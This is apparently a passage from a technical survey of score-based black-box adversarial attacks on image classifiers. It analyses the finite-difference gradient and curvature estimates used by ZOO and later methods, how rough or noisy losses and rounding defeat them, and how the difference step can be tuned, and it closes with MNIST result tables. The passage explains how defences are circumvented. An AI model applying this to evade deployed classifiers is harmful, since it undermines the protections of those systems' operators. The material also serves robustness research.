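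Gradient descent must use one update size for both variables. If it exceeds 0.02, $x$ overshoots by more each time and diverges. At 0.01, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ loses only 1 per cent of its value per step, so reducing $y$ to 1 per cent of its starting value takes $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99\approx 458$ steps. Adam with $\eta=0.01$ starts by moving both variables by 0.01 per visit, despite the hundredfold difference in curvature. From (1, 1), it needs on the order of a hundred visits to each variable.

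Chen and colleagues report using $\eta=0.01$, not 1, for all methods in their small-image tests, so each Newton step covered 1 per cent of the distance to the bottom of the measured parabola. Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and a full run of 3,000 iterations visits each pixel about 490 times. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the pixels independent, $0.99^{490}$, or 0.7 per cent, of the error would remain. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 inputs, and a run of 1,000 iterations visits each input about 42 times, which would leave 66 per cent of the error. Real losses are not quadratic, but the calculation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that ZOO-Adam usually leaves smaller distortions than ZOO-Newton, with a wider gap on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

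### Pixels that affect one another

In the example above, the best value of $x$ does not depend on $y$. In an image classifier, neighbouring pixels form edges and textures together, so changing one pixel alters the slope at others. Adding a coupling term shows what this does to coordinate-wise Newton steps:

$$f(x,y)=50x^2+0.5y^2+5xy$$

The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but the slopes are now $100x+5y$ and $y+5x$. A Newton step on $x$ gives $x=-0.05y$. The next step, on $y$, gives $y=-5x$, which is $0.25$ times the old $y$. Each pass over the two variables leaves a quarter of the error, so four passes reduce it below 1 per cent. With a coupling of 9 instead of 5, each pass would leave 81 per cent, and the same reduction would take 22 passes.

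The coupling is a cross-derivative, the amount by which the slope at one pixel changes when another pixel moves. The full table of curvatures and cross-derivatives is the Hessian matrix, and ZOO-Newton measures only its diagonal. If the attacker knew the whole matrix, here

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&5\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

they could multiply the gradient by its inverse and reach the minimum in one step. But each cross-derivative needs another query, for an image in which two pixels have moved together. Inception-v3's 268,203 inputs form about 36 billion pairs.

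ZOO's batches make the coupling problem worse, because all 128 pixel steps are computed from the same starting image. In the two-variable example, updating $x$ and $y$ simultaneously takes two rounds to reduce the error to a quarter, while updating them in turn takes one. With more variables, simultaneous steps can fail to converge. Suppose three pixels each have curvature 1 and every pair has a cross-derivative of 0.6. From the starting point (1, 1, 1), each slope is 2.2, so with $\eta=1$ each pixel moves to −1.2, then to 1.44, and the error keeps growing. Each step would be correct if the other two pixels stayed fixed, but because all three move at once, they overshoot.

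A smaller update size prevents this. If the 128 pixels are rescaled so that each has curvature 1, the diagonal of their Hessian adds up to 128. If the loss is also convex, no direction within the batch can have a curvature above that sum. A simultaneous step reduces a quadratic loss whenever $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so any $\eta$ below 2/128, or about 0.0156, is safe, including Chen and colleagues' value of 0.01. This limit covers the worst case. Much larger steps would be safe if the pixels were weakly coupled, but an attacker who can't measure the coupling can't know that in advance.

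### Rounding error in the curvature

This assumes that the attacker can measure the curvature, which is much harder than measuring the slope. In the earlier example of $x^3$ at 0.5, with loss values rounded to four decimals and $h=0.001$, the two outer values are 0.1258 and 0.1243. Their difference gives a slope of 0.75, which is correct. The second difference gives a curvature of (0.1258 − 0.2500 + 0.1243)/0.000001 = 100, but the true curvature is 3.

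The cause is the division by $h^2$. If each loss value has a rounding error of up to $r$, the numerator can be wrong by up to $4r$, because $f(x)$ counts twice, and the curvature by up to $4r/h^2$. For a 32-bit loss just above 1 ($r\approx6\times10^{-8}$) and ZOO's difference step, the error can reach 24 in the curvature and 0.0006 in the slope. Both figures are calculated from the number format.

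The curvature estimate is also very coarse. When the loss is just above 1, the spacing of 32-bit numbers limits the second difference to multiples of about 12. If the true curvature is 2, the attacker will usually see 0, 12 or −12. ZOO-Newton takes a plain gradient step when the estimate is 0 or −12, and a Newton step six times too short when it is 12. For losses between 8 and 16, the spacing and the error are eight times larger. For losses around 0.1, the error from rounding the final value shrinks to about 1.5, which is still close to the size of the curvature itself.

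A larger difference step would help. With $|f''''|$ at most $M_4$, the total error is at most

$$\frac{M_4h^2}{12}+\frac{4r}{h^2}$$

which is smallest at $h=(48r/M_4)^{1/4}$. For $M_4=1$ and the same $r$, the best step is about 0.04, and the error bound falls from 24 to about 0.0003. Chen and colleagues' step is about 400 times too small for the curvature in this example. Some later software uses a far larger step. Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, which describes its version of ZOO as Adam coordinate descent, has a default of 0.2.

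Bad curvature estimates do less damage than one might expect from these figures, because they affect only the length of a step. ZOO-Newton divides by the curvature only when it is positive, so the pixel always moves against its measured slope. As with FGSM, getting the signs mostly right can be enough to fool an undefended network. But when step lengths vary at random by a factor of 12 or 24, it is no longer useful to think of the method as Newton's method.

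### Networks with no curvature to measure

Even with perfect arithmetic, ZOO-Newton would find almost no curvature in many image classifiers. These networks are usually built with ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Between ReLUs, the network only computes weighted sums or takes maxima. As long as a small change to the image doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, or change which input to a maximum is largest, every logit is a linear function of the pixels.

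ZOO's attack loss is the difference between two logits, so it is linear in the same regions and its second derivative there is zero. The only curvature in those regions comes from the squared distance. Each pixel contributes $(x_i-x_{0,i})^2$, whose second derivative is always 2.

If $s_i$ is the slope of the attack loss, the slope of the total is $2(x_i-x_{0,i})+c\,s_i$, and the Newton step is

$$\delta=-\eta\left[(x_i-x_{0,i})+\tfrac{c}{2}s_i\right]$$

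This is a gradient step with half the update size. Every pixel has the same curvature, so dividing by it doesn't balance steep pixels against shallow ones, as it did in the two-variable example. The attacker doesn't need the extra query to estimate the curvature, since its value of 2 follows from the distance formula.

The constant 2 applies only when the attacker works with plain pixel values, as Chen and colleagues did on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they wrote each pixel as $x=(1+\tanh w)/2$ and optimised $w$, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. This change of variable adds its own curvature. Even with no curvature from the classifier, the curvature with respect to $w$ is 0.5 for a pixel at 0.5, and about −0.22 for a pixel at 0.9 where the total loss has slope 1. In the second case, ZOO-Newton would take a plain gradient step even though the loss curves upwards in the pixel itself.

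The attack loss also affects the curvature. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, is minus the logarithm of one class's score. It includes the term $\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$, which is curved even when the logits are linear. This term cancels in ZOO's difference of logarithms, but an attacker who minimises cross-entropy on a ReLU network has some real curvature to use.

At the boundary between two linear regions, the loss has a kink. Suppose the slope at a pixel jumps by $\Delta$ at a distance $a$ from the current value, with $a$ smaller than $h$. The jump adds

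$$\frac{\Delta\,(h-a)}{h^2}$$

to the second difference, which is $\Delta/h$ if the kink is exactly at the current value. A modest jump of 0.1 then adds 1,000 to the true value of 2, and the Newton step becomes about 500 times too short. If the slope drops by 0.1 instead, the measured curvature is about −998 and the attacker takes a plain gradient step. The spurious value says nothing about how far the pixel should move, and it grows as $h$ shrinks.

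With a small $h$, few measurements straddle a kink. If a pixel's range from 0 to 1 contained 100 evenly spread kinks (an invented number), a test interval of width 0.0002 would include one about 2 per cent of the time. The step of 0.04 that suited the rounding error would widen the interval to 0.08, which would contain about eight kinks. The second difference would then measure the average rate at which the slope changes across the interval. For choosing a step of similar size, that average is arguably more useful than the exact curvature of a region the pixel is about to leave.

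### Later attacks that use curvature

Later methods mostly gave up measuring one pixel at a time and combined curvature with random directions. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, change only the distribution from which the attacker draws the directions. They draw each direction $u$ from a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of an approximate Hessian $\tilde H$, and otherwise proceed as usual with one-sided differences:

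$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\eta}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+hu_j)-f(x)}{h}\,u_j,\qquad u_j\sim N(0,\tilde H^{-1})$$

The average of $(u\cdot g)\,u$ over such directions is $\tilde H^{-1}g$, so the update is on average a full Newton step that accounts for cross-derivatives. In the coupled example, typical directions would be ten times longer in $y$ than in $x$, and the two components would tend to have opposite signs.

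The attacker still needs an approximate Hessian, and Ye and colleagues offer three ways to get one. The first, based on the power method, a standard procedure for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalues, recovers the few directions of greatest curvature, but the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The second needs fewer queries and estimates the Hessian from a small batch of random samples. The third keeps only a diagonal, built from earlier gradient estimates much as Adam builds its averages, and needs no extra queries.

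They prove that the power-method version needs fewer queries when a few directions are much steeper than the rest. Ordinary random-direction descent needs a number of queries proportional to $nL/\tau$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, $L$ the largest curvature and $\tau$ the smallest. Handling the $k$ steepest directions separately replaces $L$ with the next-largest curvature. If ten directions had curvature 100 and all others had curvature 1, the bound would fall by a factor of 100, but it would still be proportional to $n$. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and, when the step size is large, a starting point close to the minimum. A neural network's loss may not satisfy either condition.

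On MNIST and ImageNet, Ye and colleagues report higher success rates with far fewer queries than both ZOO and PGD with NES gradients, especially on hard attacks. The comparison with NES is more informative, because ZOO also differs in moving one pixel at a time. But curvature may not account for the whole gain, because they also introduced descent checking, which tests whether a step has lowered the loss, and found that it alone raises success rates and reduces the number of queries.

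*Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods* (2022) avoids computing the full Hessian in another way. At each iteration, the optimiser picks a small random subspace, estimates the gradient and Hessian within it by finite differences, and takes a Newton step there. In a ten-dimensional subspace, estimating all the slopes, curvatures and cross-derivatives takes only 66 function values. The theoretical advantage again applies to strongly convex problems.

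The most recent of these methods reuses old queries. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, estimate the Hessian from the same one-sided random queries that give the gradient. Let $y_k$ be the loss at $x+hu_k$ and $\bar y$ the average loss over all $m$ stored queries. Their estimate is

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{y_k-\bar y}{h^2}\,u_ku_k^{\top}$$

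Each query contributes a matrix with an entry for every pair of pixels. The loss's slope drops out on average, because reversing $u_k$ reverses the slope's effect on $y_k$ but leaves $u_ku_k^{\top}$ unchanged. The method, ZoVH, stores queries from the last $N$ iterations and treats them as if they belonged to the current image, which multiplies the sample by $N$ without new queries. The old values become misleading if the image has moved too far since they were measured. ZoVH uses an algebraic identity to apply the regularised inverse of $\hat H$ to the gradient without writing out a matrix with a row for every pixel.

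Like the second difference, their estimator is sensitive to noise when $h$ is small. In their error bound, the part of the mean squared error caused by noise in the loss values grows as $1/h^4$, the square of the $1/h^2$ found above for rounding. The bound also increases steeply with the number of variables. Qiu and colleagues obtained errors about eight times smaller than those of a standard central-difference estimator on two 5,000-variable test functions, and nine times smaller for one layer of a small network. In the network test, however, they measured the Hessian with respect to the weights, whereas an image attack needs the Hessian with respect to the pixels.

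They also attacked a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and counted the iterations before the first success, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Uses curvature | Reuses queries | Iterations to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-direction descent | no | no | 1,629 ± 610 |
| HiZOO | yes | no | 1,045 ± 305 |
| ZoAR | no | yes | 538 ± 113 |
| ZoVH, current queries only | yes | no | 536 ± 133 |
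| ZoVH, four iterations of queries | yes | yes | 403 ± 76 |

Qiu and colleagues call the method in the top row "Vanilla ZOO", but it is plain optimisation along random directions, not the 2017 attack. The full ZoVH is four times faster than this baseline. Most of that gain does not require curvature, since ZoAR, which estimates only gradients, is already three times faster. Comparing ZoAR with the full ZoVH is the fairest test of curvature, because both reuse four iterations of queries, and in that comparison ZoVH saves 25 per cent. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten runs.

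However, the result covers only one small, undefended network with 784 inputs, about 1/340 as many as Inception-v3, and it is measured in iterations, not queries. The comparison leaves out ZOO-Adam and NES, so it doesn't show whether ZoVH would beat the attacks people actually use.

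## Theory: why rough losses mislead finite differences

The error formulas for finite differences rest on a Taylor expansion, which requires the loss to be smooth from $x-h$ to $x+h$, and many losses are not. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rough loss surface can mislead ZOO's finite differences, and that some defences owe part of their apparent strength to roughness. The error in the estimate depends on the kind of roughness and on the difference step $h$. Unless stated otherwise, the loss in the examples below has an underlying slope of 1, and the numbers are invented.

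### Kinks, jumps and plateaus

Take a kink of the kind that ReLUs produce. Suppose the slope is $a$ at the pixel's current value and changes to $b$ at a distance $d$ above it, with $d$ smaller than $h$. The symmetric difference returns a mixture of the two slopes:

$$\frac{(h+d)\,a+(h-d)\,b}{2h}$$

The current slope $a$ has at least half the weight, so the error is at most half the change in slope. The error also doesn't grow as $h$ shrinks. Kinks therefore distort the slope estimate much less than the curvature estimate.

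Jumps are worse. If the loss rises suddenly by $J$ somewhere between the lowered and the raised image, the slope estimate gains

$$\frac{J}{2h}$$

With ZOO's step of $h = 0.0001$, a jump of $J = 0.01$ in the loss turns a true slope of 1 into an estimate of 51. The jump also adds $J/h^2$, or one million, to the second difference if it lies above the coordinate's current value, and subtracts the same amount if it lies below.

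ZOO-Newton's step differs greatly between these two cases. With an upward jump just above the current value, the measured curvature is hugely positive, and with $\eta=0.01$ the pixel moves by about 0.0000005. With the jump just below, the measured curvature is negative, so the algorithm takes a plain gradient step and moves the pixel by 0.51, half its range. ZOO-Adam limits the jump's immediate effect, but the spike stays in its running average of squared slopes and shrinks later steps. If a pixel's measured slope is 1 on every visit except the fiftieth, when a jump makes it 51, the step on the hundredth visit is still only about a fifth of its normal size.

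On a plateau, the raised and lowered images have the same attack loss, so its estimated slope is zero. The squared distance still has a slope if ZOO has already changed the pixel, and this term alone then moves the pixel back towards its original value.

Plateaus and jumps often occur together and form a staircase. Defences such as thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a coarse code, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only a layer's largest outputs, introduce such jumps into the loss. Suppose the stairs have width $w$ and height $J$, so that the overall slope is $J/w$. If $2h$ is smaller than $w$, the estimate is $J/(2h)$ with probability $2h/w$ and zero otherwise, depending on the pixel's value. With stairs 0.01 wide and 0.01 high, ZOO's step gives 0 for 98 per cent of pixel values and 50 for the other 2 per cent. The average is 1, the correct overall slope, but this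 is little help to an attacker who measures each pixel only once. With $h=0.05$, the interval covers ten stairs and the estimate is 1 everywhere.

### Ripples and random noise

A ripple is a small, rapid oscillation on top of the real slope. Take the loss

$$f(x)=x+0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it repeats every 0.0006 or so. For a ripple of amplitude $A$ and frequency $k$, the symmetric difference is off by

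$$\frac{A\,\sin(kh)}{h}\,\cos(kx)$$

With $h=0.0001$, this error can reach 8.4 in either direction. The estimate has the wrong sign at about 46 per cent of pixel values, which is hardly better than chance. With $h=0.01$, the error is at most about 0.05 and the sign is always right.

With random noise, the classifier's answer changes even if the attacker submits the same image again. Suppose each loss value carries independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two values has variance $2s^2$, and dividing the difference by $2h$ divides its variance by $4h^2$. In the second difference, the middle value counts twice and contributes $4s^2$, while the outer two contribute $s^2$ each. The variances are therefore

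$$\frac{s^2}{2h^2}\ \text{for the slope},\qquad \frac{6s^2}{h^4}\ \text{for the curvature}$$

For $s=0.001$ and $h=0.0001$, the standard deviation is about 7 for the slope and 245,000 for the curvature. At $h=0.01$ the figures fall to 0.07 and 24.

Averaging repeated answers to the same image also reduces random noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from a ripple, which returns the same value every time. Against random noise, raising $h$ from $0.0001$ to $0.01$ gives the same improvement as submitting each test image 10,000 times, without the extra queries.

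| Roughness in a loss of slope 1 | Slope error at $h=0.0001$ | Slope error at $h=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kink at the current value, slope rising to 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jump of 0.01 inside the interval | 50 | 0.5 |
| Plateau 0.005 wide around the current value | −1 | −0.25 |
| Ripple of amplitude 0.001 and frequency 10,000 | up to 8.4 | up to 0.05 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.001 | typically 7 | typically 0.07 |

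Noise can also enter through the image. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) analyses a classifier that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. In the paper's one-variable illustration, an attacker wants to compare $f(1.000)$ with $f(1.001)$. If the noise is 0.08 for the first query and −0.03 for the second, the classifier evaluates $f(1.080)$ and $f(0.971)$ instead. For $f(x)=x$, the estimated slope is then −109 instead of 1. A smaller step makes the error worse, because each sampled version of the loss is discontinuous.

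Input noise particularly affects attacks that change one pixel at a time, because the noise changes every pixel. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel and the loss is linear with gradient $g$, each loss value is off by about $\sigma\|g\|$. For Inception-v3, if all slopes have a similar size, a coordinate difference matches the noise only at $h\approx366\,\sigma$. For $\sigma=0.001$ that is 0.37, more than a third of a pixel's range. A random direction also changes every pixel, so the difference along it matches the noise at about $h=0.0007$ for the same $\sigma$.

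### Choosing the difference step

Almost every error in the table shrinks as $h$ grows, but a large step can also make the estimate less accurate, because the real slope may change across the interval. The difference step should be large enough that the real change in the loss exceeds the roughness, and small enough that the real slope stays nearly constant.

Roughness creates the same trade-off as rounding error. Berahas and colleagues note that their analysis also covers a non-smooth loss that stays close to some smooth function. If the two differ by at most $A$ and the smooth function's third derivative is at most $M$, the best step is $(3A/M)^{1/3}$. For $A=0.001$ and $M=1$, the best step is 0.14 and the error is at most about 0.01, compared with a bound of 10 at ZOO's step. Even with the best step, the attacker can't be sure of the sign of a slope smaller than about 0.01.

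For random noise, Shi, Xuan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations*, give the corresponding bound on the mean squared error:

$$\frac{M^2h^4}{36}+\frac{s^2}{2h^2}$$

It is smallest at $h=(3s/M)^{1/3}$, the same formula with the standard deviation in place of the worst case.

The height of the roughness matters as well as its width. A ripple that repeats every 0.0006 but has an amplitude of only a millionth adds at most 0.01 to the estimated slope, even at $h=0.0001$. The distance the attacker intends to move the pixel also matters. In Chen and colleagues' small-image tests, the first ZOO-Adam update moves a pixel by 0.01, but the slope used for that move is measured over an interval only 0.0002 wide. This is harmless on a smooth loss, but on a rough one the average slope over the next 0.01 would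 be a better guide, and a difference step of similar size measures roughly that.

An attacker can estimate random noise by repeating a query, and fixed roughness from a table of differences between nearby loss values. The bisection method of *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* can then use this estimate of $A$ to find a step. For one-sided differences it computes

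$$r(h)=\frac{|f(x+4h)-4f(x+h)+3f(x)|}{8A}$$

The weights cancel the value and slope of the smooth part and leave only a curvature term of about $6h^2f''$. Roughness can change $r$ by at most 1. If $r$ is below 1.5, roughness may account for most of it and $h$ is too small. If $r$ is above 6, curvature dominates and $h$ is too large. For $A=0.001$ and $f''=1$, $r$ is at most about 1 at $h=0.0001$, between 2 and 4 at $h=0.063$, and close to 190 at $h=0.5$. The search multiplies or divides $h$ by four until it has bracketed a good value. The factor of four lets it reuse old queries, so most of these trials need only one new loss value. Even so, one trial for each of Inception-v3's inputs would take 268,203 queries, so an attacker would have to choose $h$ by testing a few pixels and then use it for all of them.

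Curvature measured at a single point can be a poor guide to the right step size. One of Shi and colleagues' test functions contains the term $(e^x-1)^2$, which is almost flat at the starting value $x=-8$. With a noise level of 0.1, the formula for one-sided differences gives a step of 20.5. This moves the test point far up the exponential, so the estimated slope is 3.8 billion, while the true slope is −0.0007. Losses built on raw probabilities have a similar shape, although a pixel can't move by 20.

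Shi and colleagues also found that re-estimating the curvature during a run gave more accurate solutions than estimating it once at the start. This counts against a fixed step like ZOO's, although their experiments used smooth functions of at most 300 variables with artificial noise. They regard robust finite differences on non-smooth functions as an open question. They also point out that a bad estimate during optimisation often leads to a visibly bad step. An attacker can therefore check whether the loss has fallen and change $h$ if it hasn't.

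### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Random-direction estimators can also deal with roughness by averaging over it. For a Gaussian random image $u$ with independent entries of variance 1, define the smoothed loss

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+hu)\right]$$

This is the average loss over a cloud of images around $x$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla F(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x-hu)}{2h}\,u\right]$$

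The right-hand side is the average of the random-direction estimator, so an attacker who uses this estimator follows the gradient of $F$, even if $f$ has no gradient.

$F$ is smooth even where $f$ jumps, because moving $x$ slightly changes only the weights in the average, and Gaussian weights vary smoothly. In one dimension, a jump of height $J$ becomes a ramp a few $h$ wide with a maximum slope of about $0.4J/h$. A kink becomes a gradual bend. Ripples disappear fastest, because averaging multiplies their amplitude by $e^{-k^2h^2/2}$. For the ripple above, this factor is 0.61 at $h=0.0001$ and about $10^{-22}$ at $h=0.001$.

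When directions have entries of +1 and −1, as in SPSA, all test images lie at the same L2 distance $h\sqrt n$ from $x$, so the attacker averages over a shell rather than the space inside it. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025), which uses such estimates to train networks, describes the general trade-off in which a larger step increases smoothing and reduces variance but adds bias.

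The bias is the difference between the gradient of $F$ and the gradient of the smooth loss underneath the roughness. Berahas and colleagues bound it by

$$nMh^2+\frac{\sqrt n\,A}{h}$$

where $M$ now bounds how fast the whole Hessian changes. The equivalent bound for coordinate differences is $\sqrt n\,(Mh^2/6+A/h)$. The roughness term is the same, but the term from the changing slope grows with $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, because a random direction moves the image about $\sqrt n$ times as far. Random directions therefore need a smaller step. For Inception-v3 with $A=0.001$ and $M=1$, Berahas and colleagues' rule gives about 0.012, compared with 0.14 for single pixels.

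Byun and colleagues give two examples of the bias. For the function $x\cdot x$, the sum of the squared pixels, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the average value by $n\sigma^2$, or about 15 on a 224 × 224 colour image with $\sigma=0.01$. The shift is the same for every image, so it cancels in a difference and doesn't affect the slope. The other example is a single ReLU, whose bias doesn't cancel. Averaging turns the sudden change of slope from 0 to 1 into a gradual one, with a slope of 0.5 at the kink. Two standard deviations into the sloping side, the slope is already 0.98, so only images close to a kink are affected.

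The number of queries is the larger drawback. An attacker can only estimate the smooth expectation from a finite sample, and roughness can still shift each difference by up to $A/h$. This may matter less on a large image. If every coordinate slope in Inception-v3 has size 1, the typical slope along a random direction is $\sqrt n\approx518$, while the ripple adds at most 10 at $h=0.0001$, so the random choice of directions contributes far more error than the roughness. A coordinate difference has nearly the same error from the ripple, but the slope it measures is only 1.

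Smoothing can be added to ZOO as well. Eustratiadis and colleagues sample $m$ images around the current one, compute ZOO's update for the chosen pixel at each, and apply the average:

$$\delta^*=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\delta(x+\xi_j),\qquad \xi_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

With their setting of $m=16$, a ZOO-Newton update needs 48 loss values per pixel instead of three. They found $\sigma=0.05$ suitable for normalised images. Much smaller values give no smoothing, and much larger ones produce sampled images too different from the original to be informative. They also prove that the sampled average converges to the smoothed loss as $m$ grows. However, for a 3,072-input CIFAR-10 image and 95 per cent confidence, the error bound at $m=16$ is wider than the whole range their proof allows the loss to have, so the case for 16 samples is empirical.

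Averaging the 16 updates also differs from smoothing the loss and computing one update, because the Newton rule is not linear in the loss values. If one of the 16 samples lies just above the jump from the earlier example, its update of −0.51 outweighs all the others. Averaging the slopes and curvatures first, then computing a single update from them, would be safer and use the same number of queries.

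Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, suspected that non-smooth networks make NES gradients too unreliable for PGD. Their attack instead searches for a distribution of images, all within the permitted distance of the original, whose average loss is low. It then draws images from that distribution until the classifier mislabels one. Li and colleagues argue that roughness no longer hinders this search, because the average loss depends smoothly on the centre of the distribution.

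But NES also follows the gradient of an averaged loss, so smoothness alone can't explain any advantage NATTACK has. The image each attack finally submits may matter more. PGD with NES gradients submits the centre of its cloud of samples, which on a rough loss can sit on a spike in an otherwise low region. NATTACK can keep drawing samples until one fools the classifier. In the standard setting, this search can take up to 600 iterations of 300 queries each, or 180,000 queries per image.

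### Exact gradients on rough losses

Roughness can hurt a white-box attacker more than a score-based one, who can choose the difference step $h$. An exact gradient is the limit of a finite difference as $h$ goes to zero, which is the worst choice on many rough losses. In the ripple example, the exact slope is $1+10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign at 47 per cent of pixel values. This makes it slightly less reliable than ZOO's estimate with $h=0.0001$ and far less reliable than one with $h=0.01$.

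*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example. Rounding an undefended network's logits to a very fine grid hardly changes the classifier's answers. Backpropagation then fails, because the slope of a rounding function is zero between jumps and undefined at them, but finite differences still work.

Suppose the grid spacing is 0.001 and a pixel raises one logit with slope 2. With $h=0.0001$, the logit differs by 0.0004 between the two test images, so the rounded values give a slope of 0 about 60 per cent of the time and 5 otherwise. With $h=0.01$, the estimate is always within 0.05 of the true slope. An attacker with the weights could remove the rounding step. Tramèr and colleagues use the example to show that white-box gradient attacks are not always stronger than black-box ones, although many evaluations of defences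 had assumed they were.

White-box attackers can smooth too, by averaging exact gradients at nearby images, as Eustratiadis and colleagues do in a modified version of PGD. For kinks and ripples, this gives the gradient of the smoothed loss. It fails on a pure staircase, where every gradient in the average is zero. The loss there changes only at the jumps, so only a comparison of loss values on both sides of a jump can detect the overall slope. A white-box attacker facing such a loss needs either finite differences or a differentiable substitute for the staircase, as in BPDA.

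### Eight-bit images and tree ensembles

Roughness can also come from the file format. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If pixels run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are $1/255\approx0.0039$ apart, about 39 times ZOO's difference step of 0.0001. If the attacker has to submit such files, raising or lowering a pixel of the original image by one step changes nothing, because both test images round back to the original. Every estimated slope of the attack loss is then zero, so ZOO never leaves its starting point.

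If the attacker keeps full-precision pixel values and rounds only for submission, the measured loss is another staircase. When a pixel's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, the two test images differ about 5 per cent of the time, and when they do, the estimated slope is about 20 times too large. The attacker can solve this problem by comparing the image one level up with the image one level down, which corresponds to $h=0.0039$. Both images are valid files.

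Rounding also causes trouble when the attacker saves the finished image, because any change smaller than half a level, about 0.002, disappears. An L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly over Inception-v3's inputs is only 0.001 per input, so rounding would erase the whole attack. Real perturbations are less even, but rounding can still undo them because the Carlini–Wagner objective with $\kappa=0$ favours images that have only just crossed the class boundary.

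*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) studies this effect and proposes a score-based attack that searches only among whole-number images. It reports close to 100 per cent success and better results on such images than ZOO and four other black-box attacks. Its claim that gradient-based methods cannot solve the whole-number problem because the model is not continuous seems too strong, since differences of one or more levels still measure a usable slope. However, an attack that uses only whole numbers avoids any loss from rounding at the end.

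A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches an answer. Its output can change only when an input crosses a threshold, so its exact slope is zero or undefined everywhere. The same is true of a random forest, which averages many trees. Suppose 20 trees in a forest test a given pixel, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $h=0.0001$, the two test images lie on opposite sides of a threshold only 0.4 per cent of the time. With $h=0.2$, the default in Holistic AI's version of ZOO, about eight thresholds lie between them.

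For a forest with many thresholds per pixel, a wide difference measures a real trend in the scores, so Suya and colleagues go too far when they call gradient estimation illogical for non-differentiable models. They point to attacks that don't estimate gradients. Their objection is stronger when pixels act only in combination. For example, a tree might output "dog" only if two pixels are both above their thresholds, and "cat" otherwise. If both start below, raising either one alone changes nothing, so coordinate differences are zero at every step size. The attacker can find the change only by raising both pixels in the same query.

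## Experiments on undefended networks: ZOO against a white-box attack

Chen and colleagues first tested ZOO under conditions with few of these obstacles. They ran the target networks on their own graphics cards, with no defence and no limit on queries, and read the score of every class. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the same function on the same networks but uses exact gradients, so comparing the two attacks gives a fair idea of how much an attacker loses by estimating the gradients.

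### The tests on small images

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used the networks from the original Carlini–Wagner experiments. Each has four convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, two pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, and two fully connected layers before the softmax. Networks of this design correctly classify about 99.5 per cent of MNIST digits but only about 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs.

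The untargeted tests used 200 images from each dataset. For the targeted tests, Chen and colleagues took 100 images and attacked each one nine times, once towards each wrong class, for a total of 900 attacks. They skipped images that the network already misclassified.

The white-box attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations and updated every pixel in each one. ZOO updated 128 pixels per iteration and ran for up to 3,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks tried up to nine values of $c$, starting from 0.01, to find the best one, and stopped a run if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations.

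On MNIST, the change of variable $x=(1+\tanh w)/2$ made many of ZOO's estimated slopes vanish. The slope of $x$ with respect to $w$ is $2x(1-x)$, which is tiny when a pixel is nearly black or white, as most MNIST pixels are. At $x=0.0001$, the raised and lowered images differ by only $4\times10^{-8}$ in that pixel, too little to show up in a 32-bit loss near 1 unless the loss is very steep. Chen and colleagues therefore optimized the pixel values directly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to 0 or 1, they kept the change of variable because the attack converged faster with it.

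As a second comparison, they used the substitute method of Papernot and colleagues. They started from 150 images, enlarged the set in five rounds, and gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. They then attacked the substitute with FGSM at $\epsilon=0.4$ and with Carlini–Wagner at $\kappa=20$, and sent the resulting images to the target.

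The results for MNIST were:

| Attack | Untargeted success | L2 | Minutes | Targeted success | L2 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 100% | 1.481 | 0.48 | 100% | 2.007 | 0.53 |
| ZOO-Adam | 100% | 1.496 | 1.38 | 98.9% | 1.987 | 1.62 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 1.515 | 2.75 | 98.9% | 2.057 | 2.06 |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 3.611 | 0.76 | 26.7% | 5.272 | 0.80 |
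| Substitute, FGSM | 40.6% | – | under 0.01 | 7.5% | – | under 0.01 |

And for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Untargeted success | L2 | Minutes | Targeted success | L2 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
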